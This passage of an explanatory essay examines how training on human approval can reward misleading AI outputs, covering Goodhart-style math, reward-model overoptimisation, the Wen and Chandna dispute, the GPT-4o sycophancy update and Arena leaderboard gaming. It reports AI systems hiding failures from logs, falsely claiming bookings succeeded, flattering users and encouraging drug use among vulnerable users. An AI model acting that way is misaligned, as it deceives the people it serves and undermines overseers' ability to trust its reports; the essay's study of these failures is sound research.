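How much harm this does depends on whether the chatbot can produce right answers at all. For example, suppose its wrong answers are initially split evenly between the two styles, the reward model scores every answer at its true approval rate, and β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1. If the chatbot starts with an even chance of being right on every question, the exact solution to the training objective makes it right 94% of the time, because right answers score highest. If instead it always gets half the questions right and never gets the others right, training can only change the style of its answers to those others. Approval then rises from 70% to 80%, while accuracy stays at 50%.

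In both cases, 98% of the remaining errors are persuasive. Bowkis and colleagues expect this pattern, with mistakes concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Hard tasks are more like the second case, at least until the chatbot learns to answer some of the questions it had been getting wrong.

### Approval as quality plus error

Approval can also be a matter of degree. In general,

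approval = quality + error

where the error is whatever makes raters like an answer more or less than they would with full knowledge, skill and time. Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If an answer's approval is a certain amount above average, its quality is on average above average by:

expected quality = approval × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

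Here "var" is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this identity to describe the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

For example, suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to a question and a developer keeps the one with the highest approval. Quality has a variance of 1, so a perfect judge would on average pick an answer 2.5 points above the mean. Two less than perfect groups of raters would do as follows:

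| Raters | Variance of error | Factor | Approval of the chosen answer | Its expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Poor | 4 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The answer the poor raters choose is much worse than its approval suggests, but still better than a random answer. If they had 10,000 answers to choose from, the approval of their choice would rise to 8.6 and its quality to 1.7. Under these assumptions, optimising for approval always helps, even though most of the apparent improvement is error. Optimisation can do harm only if at least one of the assumptions is false.

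### When more approval stops meaning more quality

They can fail if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³, for any x above 1, and quality follows the same bell curve as before. Answers with approval above 5 then have an average quality of about 0.8. The average falls to 0.3 for approval above 10 and to 0.03 for approval above 100, which is hardly better than choosing at random, because extremely high approval nearly always comes from an extremely large error.

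*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty cannot be relied on when errors are of the kind just described. A policy that gave answers scoring above 1,000 only 1% of the time would raise its average score by more than 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gave answers scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 attempts, its average would rise just as much, but the divergence would be only about 0.002. The average quality of its answers would barely change in either case. By contrast, the paper also shows that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise expected quality indefinitely.

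They also found that the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts were mostly consistent with light tails. Human ratings are even less likely to be heavy-tailed, because a rater who marks answers out of 10 can overrate one by at most 10 points.

But light tails are not enough on their own. In another of their examples, raters' errors average zero at every level of quality, but raters make errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. Strong optimisation still selects almost only these mediocre answers, because very high approval comes more often from a lucky error on an ordinary answer than from real excellence.

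Errors can also be larger and more favourable for worse answers. In the lease example, the confident answer A is wrong and overrated, while the hedged answer B is right and underrated. If quality and error are normal but no longer independent, the factor becomes:

(var(quality) + cov) / (var(quality) + var(error) + 2 × cov)

The covariance, cov, is negative when error tends to be high where quality is low. If quality has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so each extra point of approval comes with a quarter of a point less quality. The factor can't be negative if error varies less than quality, so raters don't have to be very accurate for optimisation to help.

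### When agreement beats accuracy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a similar condition for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. It considers prompts in which the user has a false belief that the chatbot can either endorse or correct. If endorsements score higher than corrections on average among the starting model's answers, a little optimisation makes endorsement more common. If corrections score higher, it makes endorsement less common. Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of this change, because a few endorsements with very high scores may come to dominate the model's answers.

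The analysis assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data, so the effect does not depend on errors in predicting raters' judgments. The size of the shift also depends on the starting model. If a chatbot already corrects a false belief almost every time, training has few endorsements of that belief to amplify.

To see how often the condition holds, they had a language model write 64 endorsements and 64 corrections for each of a set of prompts, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. Endorsements scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts but less common on the rest, so the same optimisation made the model more accurate on most prompts. However, the model was told which kind of answer to write, and reward models scored the answers instead of people,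 so the percentage may differ for real conversations and human raters.

The balance can also change during training, because training changes which answers the model writes. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this for systems that learn from automatic checks, under the simplifying assumption that the check accepts every right answer. Suppose it accepts 60% of answers and a quarter of those are wrong, so 45% of all answers are right. If acceptance, and with it the reward, then rises to 70% but the share of wrong answers among those accepted rises to 40%, the share of all answers that are right falls to 42%.

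They find that this process can reinforce itself. Accepted errors contribute to each training update in proportion to how common they are, so as they become more common, they can push the model harder towards further errors. This reinforcement may not happen, because learning to avoid rejected answers can also teach the model to avoid the accepted errors.

Accepting wrong answers generally does more damage than rejecting right ones, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of ways to train reasoning models. Consistently rejecting right answers tends to slow learning, but learning can stall or collapse if a model can reliably get wrong answers accepted. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that systematic errors in automatic checks can have these effects, while random errors would not. This research is about software checks, but a reward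 model that learns from people can pass on their systematic errors in the same way.

### Problems the rater cannot see

Raters sometimes make errors because they can't see what they are judging, as with the simulated robot hand that Casper and colleagues cite. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand in front of the object. Raters couldn't judge depth from one camera angle, so a hand in front of the object looked just like a hand around it. This behavior earned the same approval as grasping and was presumably easier to learn.

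The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. This worked because somebody had noticed the trick and the missing information was easy to supply. It would be harder to do the same for an AI agent that runs thousands of commands and gives its user only a short report.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what happened. In their simplest example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log. If the log contains no message about the installation, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

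Some invented numbers show how this rewards hiding. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points, skipping it 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −7, and the installation succeeds half the time. Success always appears in the log. The possible policies are then worth:

| Policy | True value | Value to a rater who thinks 20% of silent logs hide a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
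| Install and hide errors | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1.4 |

The rater thinks 20% of silent logs hide a failure, and values a hidden failure at −7, so a silent log is worth 0.2 × −7 = −1.4 to the rater. A visible failure is worth −5. Hiding errors therefore looks best to the rater, although it is the worst of the three policies. A silent log would rate below a visible failure only if the rater thought that more than about 71% of silent logs hid a failure.

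Making raters more suspicious is not a general solution, because they can end up rewarding unnecessary detail. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation normally produces no message. A rater who suspects that silence means the agent did nothing will reward the agent for producing a long, detailed log, even though the rater would prefer not to read one. They compare this to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes, but spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

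"When Your AIs Deceive You" calls hiding problems "deceptive inflation" and excessive display "overjustification". Its main theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the rater sees. RLHF favours the policy that looks best to the rater. If that policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the favoured policy must involve at least one of these two failures. This holds even with unlimited comparisons and a rater who evaluates the evidence consistently, which is more than one can expect of real people. The paper also cites experiments in which training with time-limited evaluators produced similar deception.

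A reward model could in principle account for what raters can't see. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, but a learning algorithm given the rater's beliefs found it in three. To use this method, a developer would need to know what each rater assumes about the things they can't see. Even then, the rater's comparisons may be consistent with several goals, some of which still reward hiding things from the rater.

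### Errors in predicting raters

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models concern a different source of error, the reward model's mistakes in predicting what people would approve. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how such mistakes stay hidden. A model gives each of two reasonable answers 49% of the time and a worse answer 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so its scores track quality fairly well overall. But it scores the worse answer highest, so strong optimisation makes that rare answer common.

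Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised policies to score well on those smaller models. The large model's scores rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

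They described the gain in true score with two formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- Choosing the best of n answers: gain = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

In these formulas, α sets how quickly optimisation raises the gain at first, and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. (This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the gain from choosing the best of n answers peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. The gain would return to zero at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers.

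Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors more than a smaller one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

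In newer work, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the best achievable gain to the number of comparisons, M, and the allowed KL divergence, K:

gain is roughly proportional to √min(ln M, K)

The smaller of ln M and K limits the gain. Allowing more drift than the data supports risks over-optimisation, and allowing less gives up some improvement. According to the formula, when data is the limit, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases the gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over this range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters. It fitted well, even after they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. However, a formula using ln M without the square root often fitted almost as well.

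These experiments leave out rater mistakes because the model that replaces the raters is right by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study and give the robot hand as an example of such a mistake. Better reward models close the prediction gap but not the judgement gap. In the chatbot example, a perfect reward model would predict approval of 90%, 70% and 30% for the three kinds of answer, and persuasion would still add 20 points.

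The two gaps also look different to a developer who shows raters the new outputs. Approval falls if the reward model is mispredicting the raters, but keeps rising if the raters themselves are making the errors.

### What can developers do about it?

The KL penalty works best against exploits that the starting model rarely produced. A policy's KL divergence on a prompt is 13.8 if it always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in a million attempts, but only 0.7 if it always uses a style that the starting model used half the time. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

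Stopping training early helps if quality rises and then falls, as in the experiments on prediction errors. But the developer needs some measure of quality other than approval to know when to stop. In the example where the chatbot always gets the same half of the questions wrong, accuracy stays at 50%, so stopping early limits the shift towards persuasive errors but does not make the chatbot more accurate.

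There is also a theoretical case for limiting AI systems' capabilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers very capable systems that pursue a fixed and slightly wrong goal, judged only by outcomes, in settings where almost all possible outcomes are far worse than the present. The paper concludes that such systems tend to cause catastrophes. Limiting their capabilities by the right amount, it argues, both prevents this and produces valuable results, but a developer would still have to find that amount.

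New labels correct the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the true score. With β = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds would add about 1.4. But if the same raters supply the new labels, they will probably repeat their systematic errors. Different judges may also share those errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three AI judges from different model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers that another model had learned to make convincing.

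Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. If a developer knows only which answers a check accepted, the records would be identical whether all of those answers were right or some were wrong. So no method that relies on these records alone can guarantee to reduce accepted errors without also reducing right answers. This is a worst-case result, and developers often have other reasons to suspect certain answers, but it explains why collecting more verdicts from the same source may not help.

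It does help to audit some of the accepted answers, that is, to determine whether they are actually right. When a language model's reward was rising while its correctness fell, Moya and colleagues used audits to correct its training, and its correctness rose again. Auditing hard tasks may require an expert who costs hundreds of dollars per judgement, but the developer needs to audit only some of the answers.

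A developer who knows about an error can also penalise it directly. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy may learn to express agreement in ways the detector misses.

The most hopeful reply is that honesty can be the easier way to earn approval. If raters recognise persuasive errors and approve only 20% of them, adopting the persuasive style lowers the chatbot's approval from 60% to 55%, so training favours plain answers. Accuracy can compete even when raters are less discerning, because the persuasive style earns more approval than a ten-point gain in accuracy only if raters approve more than 42% of persuasive errors. Admitting ignorance can also earn approval. If raters approve half of the answers in which the chatbot says it does not know,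 those answers do better than plain errors (30%) but worse than persuasive errors (70%).

How much training rewards outputs that only look good depends largely on how often raters approve persuasive errors. Developers can estimate this rate by including such errors among the answers raters judge, using questions whose correct answers are known. The estimate may be too low for harder questions, where raters know less and nobody knows the correct answer.

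## Has training on human approval made AI systems mislead people?

In theory, training on human approval can favour persuasive errors. The strength of the evidence that this has happened in practice depends on who gave the feedback. Paid raters usually judge answers to questions somebody else asked, while users judge answers to their own. Voters on public rankings choose between two chatbots whose names they can't see. The strongest evidence of harm in a real product comes from user feedback. The best-known experiment with paid raters has serious flaws, and on public rankings it is often hard to tell whether a model is exploiting voters or its company is exploiting the rules.

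### An experiment with paid raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models and tested whether people could still tell the models' correct outputs from incorrect ones. They chose two tasks that came with an answer key. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

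For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate their raters, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. This test-based reward agreed with raters (correlation 0.59) nearly as well as raters agreed with one another (0.63).

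The 35 raters for the reading task came from the freelancing site Upwork and were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired ten more people for each task but dropped them after a trial, for example because they agreed with everything the model wrote or pasted in answers that looked like ChatGPT's. Raters had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage visible, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For a verdict on a program, they earned between $1 and $9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were. Raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

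After RLHF, raters approved more outputs, but correctness barely changed:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

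An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time. The figures also give a rough idea of how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. If correctness had stayed exactly level, the share of programs that were wrong but approved would have risen by about 14 percentage points, and the share that were right and approved would not have risen. On the same assumption, in the reading setup with the 58.5% error rate, the share of answers that were wrong but approved would have risen by about 11 points, and the share that were right and approved would have fallen by about 5.

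The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540). The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten raters.

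Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were easier to believe. Programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters struggled to read them and relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

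Wen and colleagues also trained models using the answer key itself as the reward. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models' errors convincing. They also tried to detect the problem from inside the models. The method they used had been almost perfect at finding bad behaviour that other researchers had deliberately planted, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

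### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

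The policy received very little of the story either, because training cut its input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original training, the resulting models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. A model in this position cannot become more accurate, so it can raise its reward only by arguing better for whatever answer it has picked.

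They then corrected one of the three setups, the reading task with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had ended at about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing stories were entirely responsible for the reward hacking, but one of their experiments contradicts this. When they removed the stories and kept the other changes, accuracy fell to near chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. So the missing stories were not enough to cause it on their own, and the newer model or the new prompting must also matter. They did not have the computing time to find out which. They also count reward hacking only when reward rises and accuracy falls. This excludes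 a model whose arguments grow more persuasive while its accuracy stays near chance, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

The critique acknowledges other limits. It did not repeat the human study or retrain a model with the other reward model for reading. For programming, it found that training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. It did not test whether fixing this would change the result.

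The original researchers replied that both features were realistic. They had withheld the story from the reward model because people who are short of time cannot check long documents either, and they pointed out that developers who lack the computing power for long inputs commonly truncate them. They still regard the deception as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

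Their point about time has some force, since 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words and few people can read that in three minutes. But a rater who has the story can at least look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model could not do. The paper also presents its setup as standard practice. An appendix lists the reward models' inputs, which do not include the story, but the paper never discusses the omission or mentions the truncation.

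### What the criticism leaves standing

The human measurements are still evidence, because the criticism concerns how the models were trained. Raters who had the full passage accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models than from the same models before RLHF. But this no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has the same effect when the policy has the information it needs to answer correctly. The repaired setup suggests the opposite, at least as far as the reward model is concerned.

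The reading experiment is better evidence about tasks on which neither the policy nor the reward model can find the truth. Some hard tasks are probably like that, but a developer who noticed a model was missing nine-tenths of a document would fix it. The programming result is less flawed, but it comes from ten students and a reward that imitated human judgement instead of being trained on it. All the models had about 7 billion parameters and are long out of date.

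Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll had already helped run one of the main experiments showing this, which used user feedback.

### Feedback from users

Companies have good reasons to train on their users' reactions, since the feedback is free and plentiful and satisfied users come back. However, users may be easier to exploit than paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model generally knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's messages may reveal opinions, moods and weaknesses that the model can adapt to.

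Shapira and colleagues suggest another reason. People tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, and someone who writes a prompt containing a misconception is more likely to believe it than a stranger who rates the reply. The researchers therefore expect more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, but they have not tested this.

Williams and colleagues tested the risk with simulated users. Language models played people who gave a chatbot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after one or two exchanges. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds of training on this feedback, it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

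- **Therapy-like conversations:** it encouraged violence, theft or drug use when users wanted approval for them.
- **Booking:** when a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, it claimed that the booking had gone through.
- **Advice:** when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the bad consequences.
- **Politics:** it strongly agreed with whatever opinion the question implied, however extreme.

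The false bookings are an example of the partial observability that Lang and colleagues analysed. The bad advice in the therapy conversations is different, because the user can see everything and approves anyway.

Most real users would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so in a further version of the therapy setting only 2% of the simulated users did. The chatbot learned to recognise these vulnerable users from the conversation and encouraged them to take drugs, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This makes the problem hard to find, because a developer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal it either, because the model's scores were no different from before training.

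Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but made the model look better on the tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they were sure about New York in that weather.

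When the researchers let a trained model reason in private before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning is weak evidence of what caused the advice, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But training can produce manipulation without any plan to manipulate, so the risk exists whether or not the written reasoning is accurate.

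The experiment shows what training on exploitable feedback can do, but not how common such feedback is. Williams and colleagues had a language model write the backgrounds of the 2% to make these users seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In the advice setting, users who chose the harmful action then had a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users would be enough to cause the problem, and that running the experiment on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. Five months after they published the experiment, OpenAI released an update that showed a milder version of the problem in a real product.

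### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

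OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

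OpenAI did not explain what the main signal consisted of. If it came partly from paid raters, then one kind of human feedback was limiting a fault that another kind encouraged, which complicates the case against human feedback.

Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests that the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

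The trial with users was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to give answers that people liked. Users might give a thumbs-up to good advice or to praise for a bad idea, and the rating doesn't show which.

This is the best evidence so far that training on approval has made a deployed system worse. It involves real users, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own mistake. The cause is less certain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and did not publish a comparison in which it removed only the new signal.

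The episode also shows that people can notice a failure that individual ratings miss. They noticed this one in only a few days because the flattery was crude and appeared in a great many conversations. A wrong answer about a schedule on page 71 of a lease would not attract the same attention.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought any training on thumbs-up data was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

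### Do people reward sycophancy?

The GPT-4o episode doesn't show whether people generally prefer sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments on personal conflicts. In two of its studies, compared with people who had used a non-sycophantic AI model, those who had used a sycophantic one rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to try to repair the conflict.

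The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or take that person's point of view into account, and differences this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The researchers suggest this may be why people became less willing to make up. Refusing to make the first move is not always a mistake, since the user may have been right. But a company that trained on these ratings would teach its chatbot to leave out the other person's side.

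Sycophancy gets less reward on questions of fact. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correcting a user's false belief on most prompts. Agreement fared slightly better when the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

Yet when Shapira and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF, they found it more sycophantic overall after training. These results are compatible, because a large increase in sycophancy on a minority of prompts can outweigh small decreases on the rest. Shapira's team also cites work by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

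### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A version of the Bradley-Terry formula converts the votes into scores, and journalists, researchers and AI companies have followed the ranking closely.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models and published only the results they chose. By their count, Google tested 10 private versions between January and March 2025, and Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, tested 27.

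Choosing the best result raises a company's score even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high, equivalent to winning 53% of contests against an equal model instead of 50%. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

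LMArena's operators pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes the best of many noisy scores takes advantage of the noise.

LMArena's reply about the size of the effect is stronger. *The Leaderboard Illusion* summarises its simulation in one place as showing a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another as about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that any such figure depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected that gain to disappear as new votes came in.

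New votes remove luck from a score, but a version that voters like for bad reasons keeps its advantage, since new voters will tend to like it for the same reasons. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if private testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable where people prefer better answers, but it assumes that approval is a good guide to quality, which is disputed.

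Companies can also train on what they learn from the site. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples coming from Chatbot Arena. They compared each version with a standard competitor on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site, and also gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
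|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

They see this as a sign that models can rank higher without becoming better in general. LMArena objected that an AI model, not people, had picked the winners on ArenaHard. Practice at answering chat questions is also unlikely to teach a model many new facts, so the flat MMLU scores do not show that its chat answers had failed to improve.

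Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena ran the ranking and several of its critics worked for Cohere, whose models compete on it. LMArena disputed the charge of favouritism, saying that any company could test unreleased models and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

### A customised Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a different version from the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model consistently gave longer answers than its competitors, with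 more formatting and frequent emoticons.

The operators then added the ordinary version to the ranking. It came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying the results were "fudged a little bit".

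Meta gamed the ranking by entering a version that the public could not use, which it could have done even with an honest model. The model itself gamed the voters only if the length, formatting and emoticons of its answers won votes that their content did not deserve. That is plausible, but the votes don't show whether the answers were right. Some voters may have liked a friendlier style, which is not an error when the question is casual.

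A company that privately tests 27 versions of a model and publishes the best can raise its score without training any of them on votes. But selecting a model by votes is a weak form of optimisation, much like having a chatbot write 27 answers and keeping the one that raters like most. If voters make systematic errors, the chosen version will tend to be one that benefits from them.

The site has since tightened its rules, mostly to restrain developers. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a company that offers a model on the site before its release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until Arena retests it. Scores based on pre-release votes remain preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules would have caught the substitution of Llama 4, and they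 reduce the benefit of a lucky score.

A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and drops a line that let companies choose a model's standing instructions for the test. Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish every private result and to let each company test only a few versions at a time, perhaps three. Arena still shares those results only with the company concerned and sets no fixed limit on versions.

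## Does AI assistance make people better judges?

Raters who miss a flaw may still recognise it when an AI points it out. A person with ten minutes would probably never reach page 71 of the lease, but could read the schedule there if an AI critic named the page. Many proposals for scalable oversight rely on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

A critic could also change what training rewards. For the invented chatbot that could write plainly or persuasively, persuasion raised approval by 20 points, while getting ten more answers right in every hundred raised it by only six. Suppose a critic exposes half of the errors that raters would otherwise have approved. Persuasion then raises approval by 10 points and the extra right answers raise it by 7.5, so training still favours persuasion, but much less strongly. If the critic also reports false flaws that turn raters against a fifth of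 the right answers they would have approved, the extra right answers raise approval by only 5.7 points, which is less than without a critic.

### Early experiments with AI critics

The first experiments used models that are now outdated, but later work still follows their designs. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries of a passage. Those who also saw eight criticisms written by a model listed about 50% more flaws.

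To check whether people were accepting bad criticisms, the researchers also had writers hide a flaw in some summaries. Other people found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers considered 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help doesn't seem to have led people to accept many more bad criticisms.

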